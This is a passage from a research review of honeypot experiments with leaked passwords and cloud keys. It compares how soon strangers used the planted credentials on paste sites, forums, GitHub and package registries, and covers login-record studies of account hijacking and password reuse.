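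*SocialHEISTing*, a 2021 paper by Onaolapo, Leontiadis and colleagues, reported a much larger experiment with a very different result. The team created 1,008 Facebook accounts and leaked the passwords of two-thirds of them on three paste sites in June 2018. Facebook supplied test accounts, which look almost normal but can interact only with one another, so visitors could not harm real users. The team discarded faulty and blocked accounts, leaving 619 leaked ones. Strangers entered 284 of these, or 46%, in six months.

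The size of the leak may explain much of the gap. The Facebook team recorded 322 accesses to its 619 leaked accounts, about as many as the 326 that the UCL team recorded with only 100 accounts. If people who read paste sites have the time or interest to try only so many logins, the same number of visitors will try a smaller share of a larger leak. The comparison is rough because the services, years and channels differed, but it suggests that a password in a list of thousands may be safer than one in a list of ten, unless someone tests the whole list automatically.

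One visitor to the Facebook accounts may have done this. On 28 June, a single internet address opened 93 accounts, a third of all those entered, apparently from an Android phone and possibly with a program. If that visitor had never found the lists, the share of accounts entered could have been as low as 31%. Half of the addresses opened only one account.

The same visitor also distorts the timing, because the 93 logins produced a jump in the curve just after day 25. By day 25, more than half of the accounts that anyone entered had already received their first visit. The team also measured every account's delay from 1 June, although it kept posting passwords until 22 June. A password first posted on 20 June and used the next day would count as a 20-day delay. Real times to first attempt were therefore probably shorter than the published curve suggests.

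The few accesses Wardle recorded show that the delay before leaked credentials are used can vary widely, even between similar leaks. Two of the pastes each contained one email address and one plain-text password for a Dropbox account. Someone used the credentials from the first paste after exactly an hour and those from the second after almost 100 hours. The first paste appeared in the paste site's search results almost at once, while the second never did during the study.

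The fastest access came after 34 minutes, even though the visitor had to follow a link in the paste to a shared folder, open a spreadsheet and find the password there. Two more people used the same password about 27 days later. By then the paste's views had risen from about 200 to more than 500, so roughly 300 extra views had led to only two logins. An owner therefore can't tell from a paste's view count how many people tried the password.

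### What attracts visitors

The Facebook team tested whether the apparent age and sex of an account's owner affected what visitors did. Visitors wrote more messages and posts from teenagers' accounts, and added or removed friends more often in adults' and women's accounts. They edited profiles only 12 times, all in men's accounts, and one or two visitors could have made most of those edits. Strangers also sent friend requests or messages to 46 accounts whose passwords the team had never leaked, so a leak can expose an owner's friends to unwanted contact.

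Bernard-Jones and colleagues studied the effect of language by setting up ten accounts each in English, Romanian and Greek, and hiding fake bank details in half of the 30. The bank details were involved in 30% of the recorded actions in the Greek accounts, compared with 13% in the English accounts and 16% in the Romanian ones, although the researchers had expected Greek to be a barrier. Only two accesses came from Greek-speaking countries. The researchers suspect that visitors used online translation to search for financial words, which would also explain why they stayed longer in the Greek accounts.

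The evidence for this is fairly weak. The association was statistically significant but small, and the researchers had removed 210 of the 650 recorded actions because a few visitors had opened everything they could find. With so few accounts, one more persistent visitor could have changed the result. Language did not keep people out, since there was activity in at least nine of the ten Greek accounts.

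Both experiments studied people who had already logged in to the accounts. *Sweeter than honey* (Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a more valuable-looking leak makes people more likely to try the passwords. In August 2022 the team leaked 176 Gmail accounts on a hacker forum, in eight posts of 22 accounts each, and monitored each account for 60 days. Every post claimed to come from a larger collection. Each post's title put that collection at either 5,000 or 1.5 million accounts, and half of the titles also promised access to other services such as PayPal, Netflix and Spotify. The team assigned the accounts to the posts at random.

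Visitors entered the correct password for 48 of the 88 accounts that came with a promise of other services, and for 9 of the 88 that did not. Half of the accounts with the promise received an attempt within 5 days. The claimed size of the collection made little difference. Visitors attempted to access 26 of the 88 accounts from the "small" collection and 31 of the 88 from the "large" one.

Stibbe and colleagues estimated that the promise multiplied the odds of an attempt by almost 137, but they effectively had only eight posts to compare. Someone who opens a post can try all 22 passwords in it, so accounts in the same post tend to have the same outcome. The analysis allowed for this and the result was statistically significant, but not when they left out a single influential account. The size of the estimate is therefore close to meaningless, although the direction is plausible.

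The promise may have worked mainly by getting people to open the post. Where the researchers could count views, posts with the promise had 197 to 295, while those without had 55 to 118. Replies rose roughly in proportion to views. Since forum members generally had to reply to see the passwords, this suggests that people who opened a post were about equally interested whether or not it made the promise. Thieves may often choose an account by the title of a post, before they know anything about the account itself.

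### How far the results can be compared

| Study | Data from | Leak channel | Decoys leaked | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onaolapo and colleagues (Gmail) | 2015–16 | Paste sites | 50 | Accounts entered | 82% |
| | | Open forums | 30 | Accounts entered | 100% |
| | | Malware | 20 | Accounts entered | 95% |
| Yeung and Salsburg | 2017 | Paste site | About 100 | Attempted logins and payments | 1,227 attempts in two weeks |
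| Bernard-Jones and colleagues | Published 2017 | Paste sites | 30 | Accounts with activity | 97% |
| Imperva | About 2017 | Phishing | 200 leaks | Accounts entered | 44% |
| Wardle | 2018 | Paste sites | 11 | Identities with an account entered | 27% |
| Onaolapo and colleagues (Facebook) | 2018 | Paste sites | 619 | Accounts entered | 46% |
| Agari | 2020–21 | Phishing | Over 8,000 | Accounts with activity | Nearly 40% |
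| Stibbe and colleagues | 2022 | Hacker forum | 176 | Correct passwords tried | 32% |
| | | | | Accounts entered | 7% |

Strangers entered every forum account in the UCL study but only 7% of those in the study by Stibbe and colleagues. Google had switched off its suspicious-login filter for the UCL team. By 2022, it was asking anyone who logged in to such an account from a new device for a code sent by text message. Most visitors gave up at that point, though they could have received the code on any phone number. If Stibbe and colleagues had recorded only successful logins, they would have missed most of the people who tried the leaked password.

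But the code can't explain the whole difference, because visitors tried only 32% of the accounts. Some may have run into the code on one account and skipped the rest of the list. Stibbe and colleagues also posted under new usernames with no reputation on the forum, and someone removed two of their eight posts. Only members who replied or paid could see the passwords, which must have reduced the audience further.

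The FTC's result can't be compared directly with the others, because 1,227 attempts could mean that strangers tried every consumer's details a dozen times or a few people's details hundreds of times. Wardle's 27% combines plain-text passwords, all of which someone used, with scrambled ones that nobody did. The UCL percentages come from accounts watched for seven months, whereas Bernard-Jones and colleagues stopped after 15 days and could have missed slower visitors if many accounts had been left to enter.

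The channels still differ after allowing for all this. In both phishing experiments, more than half of the passwords went unused, even though each had gone straight to someone trying to steal it. Some thieves may have lost their phishing site before collecting the passwords, or may have had more than they could use. Intruders usually entered a larger share of accounts when the passwords were posted publicly, except when the list was very long or its passwords were scrambled.

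None of these experiments covered the private markets where criminals buy accounts one by one, but a recent case shows that decoys can work there too. The security company Resecurity planted a fake account on an underground marketplace for stolen credentials, and in early January 2026 a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters boasted of having hacked the company. The group had entered a system full of invented data, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Trap Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters in Honeypot*. The trap exposed information about the group's servers, but a single planted account can't show how many accounts on such a market are sold, or how soon the buyers log in.

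## Experiments with decoy cloud keys

When an AWS key appears on GitHub, someone usually tries it within minutes. In the experiments on consumer accounts, most leaked passwords were first used hours or days later, if at all. Cloud keys are tried sooner largely because programs can find and test them without human help.

### How programs find cloud keys

Cloud providers generate keys at random in a fixed format, so a program can find them in millions of lines of code. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild* (2025), distinguish structured secrets like these from passwords that people choose, which can look like any other text. When they tested six search tools on secrets of all kinds, only about 27% of what the best tool flagged was a real secret. A thief looking for AWS keys can easily rule out false alarms, because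 one request to AWS shows whether a key works.

Fixed formats also help researchers find leaked keys. *How Bad Can It Git* reports a search of billions of GitHub files for private keys and for keys in the distinctive formats used by 11 platforms. The search found leaks in more than 100,000 repositories and thousands of new secrets every day.

GitHub publishes a feed of public activity, so a program looking for secrets doesn't have to keep searching the whole site. In *Most publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Truffle Security, which makes the TruffleHog scanner, reports collecting 10,000 working secrets from this feed between 28 September and 17 October 2023, or about 500 a day. GitHub delays the feed slightly to give its own scanner a head start, according to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024). The same post suggests that thieves pay less attention to GitLab,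 a rival site, because it has fewer public repositories and makes new code harder to track.

Package registries, where developers download ready-made software components, also make new uploads easy to follow. Truffle Security's *Mirror mirror on the wall secrets leaked from repos all* describes a developer who accidentally published an AWS key on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The developer withdrew the package immediately, but sites that mirror npm had already copied it.

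Volunteers run some of the programs that scan package registries for keys. *I scanned every package on PyPi and found 57 live AWS keys* describes one that checks new releases on three registries, including PyPI, the main registry for Python. When it finds AWS keys, it saves a report in a GitHub repository. If that repository is public, a key that leaked through PyPI leaks again through GitHub, and anyone measuring how soon people try to use the key could attribute those attempts to the wrong leak.

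### Keys on GitHub

In 2020, researchers at Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, published AWS keys in public GitHub repositories. Someone started abusing one after a minute, according to Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*. The first intruder had listed the account's machines, users and permissions less than four minutes after the leak. Most of the attacks came within an hour. Comparitech did not report how many keys it leaked, so the one-minute figure could be typical or the fastest of many.

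The security researcher Andrzej Dyjak got a slower result the same year. Repeated attempts to use his decoy AWS key on GitHub began after 11 minutes, according to The Daily Swig's *Do you want to know a secret?* A similar key on GitLab was tried only once, after 62 minutes. Dyjak also leaked a decoy token for the workplace chat service Slack on each site, and nobody used either one. Thieves may look specifically for AWS keys, though two Slack tokens are too few to show this.

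Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) describes decoy AWS keys that the company planted in nine kinds of place between January and May 2023. Someone used a key from GitHub two minutes after Orca planted it. Orca then deleted a key from the current version of a file but left it in the file's history, which GitHub keeps. Some visitors still used the key from the history, though fewer did.

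Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, hid its keys in the same way in August 2023. It copied existing repositories, added a key to a random file and immediately deleted the key, so that it remained only in the history. An intruder was using the key within five minutes of the leak, according to Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air*. The team had initially leaked keys in an encoded form that hid their usual format, and nobody used them.

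Unit 42 also had to keep the intruder from recognising its decoys. AWS keys can reveal which account they belong to, and the team concluded that the intruder had blocklisted Unit 42's original account after repeated leaks. The team therefore wrote software that created a new AWS account and a new repository for each leak. Experimenters who reuse one account may undercount attempts, because the most experienced thieves have learned to ignore it.

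In 2024 Pack, then an intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, posted one canary key on GitHub and received so many alerts within minutes that he turned them off. He hid another in the source code of an online shop, and someone tried it once, three days later. Pack points out that a program may have collected it much earlier.

The most recent of these experiments is the only one with a large, stated number of keys on GitHub. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put one AWS key in each of 75 private repositories and then made the repositories public. It made each one private again after one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The first attempt to use a key came after 6 minutes, and most keys that anyone tried were first tried at around 8 minutes.

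Three outside parties used the keys. One tried 32, another 8 and the third 2. These may overlap, so outsiders tried between 32 and 42 of the 75 keys, or 43% to 56%. Nobody tried any of the 15 keys that were public for only a minute. Excluding those, the share is 53% to 70%. Even on GitHub, many keys that were public for longer than a minute went untested.

The times also suggest a fixed delay. If first attempts came at random after an average of 8 minutes, the fastest of 32 would come after about 15 seconds on average. A 6-minute gap before any attempt makes more sense if the main program checked for newly public repositories on a schedule, or took several minutes to process what it found. The 6 minutes may therefore reflect how fast one program worked in one month, and a different program could be faster.

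Codatus's data can't support its conclusion that a newly public repository "stays undiscovered for 6 minutes". GitHub's scanner detected the keys as soon as they became public. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about nine of the repositories, yet Codatus could not link any use of a key to GitGuardian. A thief could likewise have copied a key in the first minute without testing it. The result of 0 out of 15 also doesn't prove that a one-minute leak is safe. If each key independently had an 18% chance of receiving an attempt, all 15 would still go untouched about 5% of the time.

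Hiding a repository again did not stop the attempts. Of the 139 uses that Codatus recorded, 38 came after the repository had become private.

### Registries, paste sites and other places

Most experimenters have planted their decoy keys on GitHub. In 2024, Idan Ben Ari of the security consultancy Cybenari planted them in a wider range of places, generally one in each. Someone tried the key on npm within 60 seconds, the fastest attempt, while the key on Docker Hub went untried for 6.9 days, according to ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials*. Nobody used the keys on GitLab, on the code site Bitbucket or on JSFiddle, a site for testing snippets of web code, according to prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translation of Ben Ari's account. A key on Pastebin behind the password "123456" also went unused.

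Clutch Security, which sells software for managing machine credentials, ran a similar experiment and published it in December 2024. *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (Help Net Security, 2024) reports the results for 14 kinds of location. Attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and those from PyPI, Pastebin and a forum for the developer tool Postman within hours. They took one to five days to use keys from most of the other sites. Nobody used Clutch's keys on npm, where Ben Ari had recorded his fastest attempt.

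The security company Entro leaked AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* (2025) reports that the first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. This average is hard to reconcile with Clutch's result of at least a day on Reddit. If even one of Entro's keys had gone a day without an attempt, an average of 17 minutes would require at least 85 keys. Either Reddit was much faster in Entro's test, or the average leaves out slow and untouched keys. Cabra's chart of times for each site uses Cybenari's data, so it does not confirm Cybenari's results.

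Several of the published times also leave out a period when the keys were already public. Orca put keys in 13 public storage folders on AWS, and visitors at first found only one folder. Orca then advertised nine of the folders' names online. The first visitor arrived within an hour of the advertisement, and someone used a key within eight hours of it. Orca also put keys in container images on Amazon's registry, where nobody took them for two months. Orca then posted a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow that told readers how to reach one of the images, and two visitors eventually used the keys.

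CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measures an even shorter interval, the time between someone reading an exposed key and someone using it. In May 2026 the site's researchers exposed decoy AWS keys on a server that appeared to run AI software. In six cases, someone used a key 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor had read it, and in a seventh it took 37 minutes. But the earliest of these readings came on the second day of observation, so the keys had probably been exposed for many hours before anyone tried one. To estimate how long a newly exposed key will stay unused, an owner would also need to know how long thieves took to find the server.

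The table gives the time to the first attempt in each channel. "None" means the experimenters recorded no attempt, and a dash means they did not test that channel or did not publish a separate time for it.

| Leak channel | Cybenari, 2024 | Clutch, 2024 | Orca, 2023 | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, public code | 127 seconds | Minutes | 2 minutes | Comparitech, 2020: 1 minute; Dyjak, 2020: 11 minutes; Unit 42, 2023: within 5 minutes; Pack, 2024: minutes |
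| GitHub, private code made public | – | – | – | Codatus, 2026: 6 minutes |
| GitLab | None | 1–5 days | – | Dyjak, 2020: 62 minutes; ramimac.me, 2024: none in a week |
| Bitbucket | None | – | – | – |
| npm | Under 60 seconds | None | – | – |
| PyPI | 119 seconds | Hours | – | – |
| Crates.io (registry for Rust) | – | 1–5 days | – | – |
| Docker Hub | 6.9 days | Minutes | None | – |
| Amazon's container registry | – | – | 4 months, after advertising | – |
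| Pastebin | 50 minutes | Hours | – | – |
| JSFiddle | None | 1–5 days | – | – |
| Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora | – | 1–5 days | – | – |
| GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit combined | – | – | – | Entro, 2025: 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Web page | 47 hours | – | None | Pack, 2024: 3 days |
| Public cloud storage | None until advertised | – | 8 hours, after advertising | – |

All eight experiments that report a separate time for GitHub recorded the first attempt to use a key within 11 minutes, although the experimenters worked independently and the experiments spanned six years. For almost every other channel with more than one result, the times differ by hours or days. Most of the GitHub times are for the key that was tried soonest, so they don't show how many keys were never tried.

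### The conflict over Docker Hub

Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Clutch recorded the first use of a decoy key there within minutes, whereas Ben Ari recorded it after 6.9 days. Nobody downloaded Orca Security's image. Orca suggests that thieves avoid the site because they would have to download a whole image to see what is in it, whereas they can read code on GitHub directly.

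Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between Clutch's and Ben Ari's results. Suppose someone first tried Clutch's key after 10 minutes. Ben Ari's key then went about 1,000 times as long without an attempt. If every key on Docker Hub faces the same constant risk of an attempt, a gap at least that large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This uses the same formula as for the FTC's two postings, 2/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the ratio of the two times.

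So something else probably differed, but there are too many possibilities to tell what. Thieves may have started scanning Docker Hub between the two experiments. Clutch's image may have had a more tempting name, or a program may have copied its key to another site. Thieves may also scan some new images and miss others. If a third of images received an attempt within minutes, a third after days and a third never, three experiments with one key each would produce one of each result 22% of the time.

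Experiments with one key each can't distinguish between these explanations, because everything that differs between the images also differs between the experiments. They are also too few to estimate precisely the share of keys that thieves find quickly. If Clutch, like the others, used a single image, one of three keys received an attempt within minutes, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%. If one team leaked 20 keys independently and saw attempts on 10 within minutes, the interval would narrow to between 27% and 73%. The team could also vary the images' names to see whether that mattered.

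The two npm results differ just as much, and Ben Ari's own doubts about his result may explain why. He believes that some legitimate services download and run every new package, probably to check what it does. His package was a working program with the canary key in its code, so a service that ran it could have triggered the key without anyone having looked for it. He still blames an attacker for some of the calls, because one internet address repeatedly used the keys from both npm and PyPI, but a service that tests packages from both registries could do the same. An attempt within 60 seconds on npm is therefore much weaker evidence of theft than an attempt within two minutes on GitHub, where a visitor normally has to find the key and decide to use it.

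### Who tries the keys

Many of the attempts to use keys leaked on GitHub may be harmless, like those from the one company that made almost all the calls with Pack's key. Orca traced some of the calls made with its own GitHub keys to a GitGuardian scanner, which kept returning for up to seven days.

The number of internet addresses is also a poor guide to the number of people. Comparitech recorded calls from 547 addresses and believes that attackers used proxies, which let one person send each request from a different address. Two addresses in Mumbai made the most attempts on Orca's GitHub keys. They sent the same calls milliseconds apart, so Orca suspects that one person or group controlled both. In the CyberDesserts experiment, some of the machines that tested keys had never visited the server that held them. Either someone else had read the keys and passed them on, or one operator had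 used separate machines to collect and test them.

Of the 139 uses of Codatus's keys, 126 came from two addresses that the company attributes to a single operation, which tested the same keys repeatedly for a day. Without that operation, outsiders would have tried at most 10 of the 75 keys. The chance that someone tries a newly public key may therefore depend heavily on whether one or two such operations are running that week.

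Lists of known malicious addresses are also little help in separating criminals from harmless scanners. Ben Ari checked the 45 addresses that used his keys against 92 security services. Of the 4,140 results, 7 were "malicious" and 2 were "suspicious". Most services had no rating for the addresses, so this doesn't show that the visitors were harmless.

It is also hard to tell people from programs. Entro recorded some requests that appeared to come from the Firefox browser, which Cabra takes as a sign that people tried the keys by hand. But a program can easily imitate a browser, as prog.world notes about this kind of data.

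### Testing a key and abusing it

Volunteers and thieves may both begin by asking AWS whose key they have, so an experiment can show harmful intent only if it records what people tried to do with the key next.

In the Codatus experiment, 134 of the 139 uses only checked whether a key still worked. The other five came from one host, which tried to list the account's virtual machines and databases. Of the calls made with the keys Orca left on GitHub, a quarter were to find out whose key it was, and most of the rest were to get information about the account. Someone used a key from one of Orca's storage folders to try to create a new user, which would have let them back in after the owner revoked the key. That attempt made up 9% of the calls made with the storage-folder keys, but the published percentages fit a total of only 11 calls, so it may have been a single request.

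Harmful attempts were much more common in other experiments. Within a minute of Comparitech leaking a second key, AWS received more than 1,000 requests to start virtual machines with it. The attacker asked only for the largest ones, which would have run up a huge bill. People who used Entro's keys first checked how much the account was spending and which AI models it could use, then tried hundreds of times to run the models. Entro had set the permissions so that every attempt failed. Ben Ari also recorded many attempts to run AI models, an early sign of the trade in stolen AI access. Clutch reported that intruders tried to gain more permissions and move deeper into its test accounts, but Help Net Security gives no count of these attempts.

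Unit 42 went further than the other teams by letting the attack succeed. AWS's partial block on leaked keys at first prevented any damage, so the team repeatedly removed it. The intruder's software then made more than 400 API calls in seven minutes and started large virtual machines in several parts of the world to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, the team counted 474 machines mining for the same operation, some of which probably belonged to real victims.

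The decoys' permissions may partly explain the difference between these experiments. If AWS refuses almost every request, a thief may give up after the first one, and the log will show only what looks like a harmless test. Codatus describes its keys as tripwires, so the small share of harmful attempts could reflect how little the keys allowed. Real keys often allow much more. To measure how often a test leads to abuse, researchers would have to leak keys with different permissions in the same place and at the same time.

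Codatus and Entro also differ on what thieves do first. Requests to identify a key's owner made up most of the calls in the Codatus experiment, but Entro saw none. Cabra suggests that attackers avoid this request because they know defenders watch for it. A simpler explanation is that a few visitors make most of the calls in each experiment, and Entro happened to attract different ones.

### Commercial interests and missing replications

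Most of these experimenters sell protection against the danger they measured. Orca, Palo Alto Networks, Clutch and Entro sell security software. Codatus announced its results alongside a planned $99-a-month service that would warn companies when a repository becomes public. These interests give the companies a reason to lead with the fastest attempt and little reason to publish an experiment in which nothing happened, though they don't make the recorded times false.

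Clutch Security (2024) reports that when it replaced its keys every hour and leaked the new ones, attackers used them at the same rate as before. The company presents this as proof that regular replacement of keys, known as rotation, fails. But the experiment shows only that rotation doesn't protect an owner who leaks every replacement. If an owner leaks one key and replaces it an hour later, anyone who copied that key still loses access.

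Experimenters with less to sell confirm some of the companies' results. Pack and Dyjak both saw attempts to use keys leaked on GitHub within minutes. A post on ramimac.me reports that nobody touched a key leaked on GitLab for a week, a result that a company might not have published. It also lists 11 earlier write-ups of deliberate AWS key leaks from 2020 to 2024, and notes that most of them used GitHub. There is therefore much less evidence about other places than one might expect from the number of experiments.

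No academic group appears to have repeated these experiments in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead counted exposed secrets. Zhou and colleagues found them in 25% of 4,280 popular GitHub repositories and 7% of 668,847 PyPI packages. Demir and colleagues checked which keys on public websites still worked. Neither team could see whether strangers had tried the keys. A useful replication would leak dozens of keys separately in each place, at random times, and report how many keys nobody tried. It would also have to avoid the free canary keys that TruffleHog recognises.

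## What login records and breach investigations show

Records of logins to real accounts are needed to learn how often ordinary people lose their accounts and what happens to passwords that thieves keep to themselves. Decoy experiments show only what strangers do with passwords that researchers chose to leak. Usually only the company or university running the accounts can see the login records.

### How often people lose their accounts

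*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) covers "manual hijacking", in which a person breaks into an account and looks for a way to make money from it. Google recorded an average of 9 cases a day per million active users in 2012 and 2013, or about 1 user in 300 each year if no user is hijacked twice. The count includes break-ins that Google stopped partway through, but not the far larger number of accounts that automated programs took over, often to send spam.

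The paper also describes the decoy test that Bloomberg reported, in which the team typed one fake login into each of 200 randomly chosen phishing pages in November 2012. Hijackers tried a fifth of the accounts within 30 minutes and half within 7 hours. Both shares are of all 200 accounts, including those nobody tried. In Agari's later experiment, people had logged in by hand with only about 20% of all the leaked passwords after 12 hours. Part of the gap may be because Google's team could also see failed attempts in its logs.

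Some delays may reflect the hijackers' working hours. Google followed five hijackers for a short time. They started work at about the same time every day, took the same one-hour lunch break and did little at weekends. They also went through newly collected passwords at a set time. If other hijackers work this way, a password stolen on a Friday evening may go untouched until Monday, even if the account is valuable.

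After logging in, hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting. They mostly searched the mail for financial terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on accounts that looked promising and left the others. Many of the visitors who only logged in to the decoy Gmail accounts at UCL may have been making the same quick check.

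Hijackers also targeted their victims' friends. Over 60 days, Bursztein and colleagues found 36 times as many hijackings among 3,000 contacts of hijacked users as among 3,000 random users. A higher rate among contacts is believable, because hijackers often send phishing messages to a victim's contacts, but the size of the difference is much less certain. At 9 cases per million users a day, only one or two of the random users would have lost an account in that time, so one case more or less would change the ratio greatly.

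### More passwords than thieves can use

Google can also observe thefts that never reach a public site. Many phishing kits email each stolen password to the thief, and 72% of the addresses that Thomas and colleagues found in such kits were Gmail accounts. The team wrote rules to recognise these messages and counted 12.4 million sent to 19,311 mailboxes between March 2016 and March 2017.

The thieves' 50 busiest mailboxes received 26% of the stolen credentials, or roughly 65,000 each over the year. Checking that many accounts by hand, at three minutes each, would take more than 3,200 hours, well over a full-time working year. Some of the credentials would have been wrong or useless, but the thief would have had to try them to find out. The time required could explain why so many phished decoy passwords went unused in the Imperva and Agari experiments.

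### Which leaks lead to hijacking

Thomas and colleagues then checked how often Google accounts with exposed passwords were hijacked. They compared accounts whose exposed password still worked with a random sample of all Google accounts. The comparison uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| How the password leaked | Google accounts identified | Exposed password still worked | Odds of hijacking, compared with a random account |
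|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of another company | 751 million | 6.9% | 11.6 times |
| Keylogger | 1,616 | 11.9% | 38.5 times |
| Phishing kit | 2.3 million | 24.8% | 463.4 times |

To work out their own risk from the last column, account owners would need to know how often random accounts are hijacked, which the team did not publish. If 1 in 1,000 random accounts was hijacked during the year, the odds imply that about 32% of the phishing victims and 1% of the breach victims were hijacked too. If the rate was 1 in 10,000, those shares fall to about 4% and 0.1%. In either case, most people whose working password had leaked kept control of their accounts that year.

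The team published odds ratios because Google's systems miss an unknown number of hijackings. If the systems miss the same share in every group, the ratios barely change. But a thief who imitates the victim well may be harder to detect, in which case the true ratio for phishing would be higher.

The team also attributes the differences partly to imitation. Google blocks or questions logins that don't fit a user's habits, and a thief who knows the victim's location can connect through a nearby computer. 83% of the phishing kits recorded location, while the breach data included it for only 4% of victims. This doesn't explain why phishing victims were so much more likely to be hijacked than keylogger victims, since 74% of the keyloggers also recorded location, and they recorded details of the victim's device far more often than phishing kits did. Phishing kits did ask more often for phone numbers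 and the answers to security questions. The keylogger figure is also based on only 192 accounts with working passwords. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would represent about seven hijackings.

These odds reflect Google's defences in 2016 and 2017. By 2022, Google was asking people who tried to log in to Stibbe and colleagues' decoy accounts for a code sent by text message, and most of them gave up. A phished password alone may therefore be less useful to a thief now.

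### Break-ins that look like normal logins

A login with a stolen password may leave nothing unusual in the records. Bursztein and colleagues found that hijackers tried an average of 9.6 accounts from each IP address, few enough to pass for a household or small office. They had the correct password, or a trivial variant of it, 75% of the time. Once logged in, they searched the mail, set up filters and changed settings, as ordinary users do.

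Hijackings are harder to detect because they are rare. Suppose a detector catches all 9 daily cases among a million users, but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 normal users each day. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more hijackings.

Victims often fail to notice that their accounts have been hijacked. When Google detects a hijacking, it locks the account until the owner proves who they are. Thomas and colleagues found that the median owner took 168 days to get back in, partly because many didn't know what had happened.

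Login records are especially poor at capturing long delays between theft and use because companies don't keep them for long. Google soon erases or strips many of its login records to protect privacy and save storage, and several of the datasets in the 2014 paper cover only a few weeks. Researchers can easily measure the delay when a thief uses a password the same afternoon, but they may be unable to connect a login with a theft three years earlier.

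### Breaches that nobody announced

Researchers at the University of California San Diego avoided the problem of normal-looking logins by monitoring mailboxes that nobody had a reason to enter. Their system, Tripwire, detects break-ins at websites without the sites' help (DeBlasio, 2018, *Countering financially-motivated malicious actors on the Internet*).

A large email provider created mailboxes for invented people, each with its own address and password. A program then registered each address at a single website, using the same password as its mailbox. A thief could steal that password only from the website, the email provider or the researchers' own database. The provider told the researchers about every successful login to the mailboxes. If a stranger logged in to one, the researchers concluded that the password had leaked from the website where its address was registered.

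To rule out a break-in at the provider or the research group, the team kept more than 100,000 other mailboxes that it never used to register anywhere. Their passwords were stored in the same databases, so a thief who had broken into either place would probably have used some of them, but nobody ever did.

Tripwire registered at an estimated 2,302 sites, and by February 2017 it had detected breaches at 19 of them, or 0.8%. One was run by a well-known American company with more than 45 million active customers. Only one of the 19 breaches had been publicly acknowledged. The team contacted the other 18 sites. Six replied, one confirmed a breach, and none is known to have told its users. A count of leaked passwords based on public announcements would have missed nearly all of these thefts. Honeywords could also have exposed the thefts, but only if the sites had installed them.

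The true number of breached sites may be higher, because Tripwire detects a breach only if a thief logs in to the mailbox with the stolen password. DeBlasio also looked at 50 publicly known breaches that Tripwire had missed. In almost every case, Tripwire had no account at the site, often because the site was too small for the study or the program couldn't complete the registration form. These misses therefore don't show how often thieves steal a database without trying the passwords on email accounts.

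The team usually registered twice at each site, once with a random password and once with a weak one made of a dictionary word and a digit. At ten sites, intruders used the random password, so the site had probably stored passwords as plain text or scrambled them badly. At eight others, they used only the weak one, so a strong password seems to have protected its owner there even after the breach.

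Tripwire also puts an upper limit on how long thieves waited. A thief can't steal a password before someone registers it, so the delay can't have been longer than the time from registration to the first login, which ranged from 3 to 639 days. In the 3-day case, both the theft and the first login must have happened within those three days. The 639-day case provides little information by itself, because the theft could have happened at any point in that period.

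The breach date is known, however, for Bitcointalk, a cryptocurrency forum that intruders entered in May 2015. The first recorded login to the Tripwire mailbox came about 18 months later, after reports that someone was selling the forum's database. An earlier login is possible, because the email provider had deleted its records for 20 March to 1 June 2015 before the team collected them. In the same study, someone used another stolen password within three days of its theft.

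Intruders logged in more than once to 26 of the 30 mailboxes they entered, including one they logged in to 363 times. In some cases they returned for more than a year, mostly to collect the mail.

### Reused passwords at one university

Tripwire's mailboxes always had the same password as the website account. Real people are less consistent, so the harm from credential stuffing depends on how many people reuse passwords and how many of their accounts criminals try. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) measured both at the University of Chicago in *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*.

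The university doesn't let people return to an old password, so it had kept a scrambled copy of every password since late 2002, with the dates when each was in use. The researchers searched leaks from more than 450 websites, along with 12 large compilations of leaked data, for people who might have university accounts. They cracked scrambled passwords where they could and made small changes to passwords, such as adding an exclamation mark. The university's security staff then checked these guesses against the stored passwords.

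The researchers guessed at least one past or current password for 32% of the 14,328 people whose university email address appeared in a leak. When they also counted people matched only by username, the share fell to 6.5%, because many of those matches were probably strangers with the same username. They guessed 12,247 passwords in total, and just over half were identical to the leaked ones.

The guessed passwords had been in use for a median of 6.2 years. Five years after a typical leak became public, about half of the affected accounts were still vulnerable. Checking new passwords against known leaks would not have prevented most of this exposure, because people had usually chosen the password before the leak became public. Raising the minimum length from 8 to 12 characters around the start of 2015 seems to have helped more, as the number of guessable passwords in use fell steeply afterwards.

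Most of the guessed passwords had apparently never been abused. When staff saw suspicious activity on an account, they forced a password change and recorded it. Nisenoff and colleagues linked such a change to 42% of the passwords that matched a leak exactly and 11% of those that were variations on a leaked password, or about 28% of all 12,247 guessed passwords. But 5,398 of the 12,247 had gone out of use before the matching leak became public. Excluding those, the share could be as high as about half.

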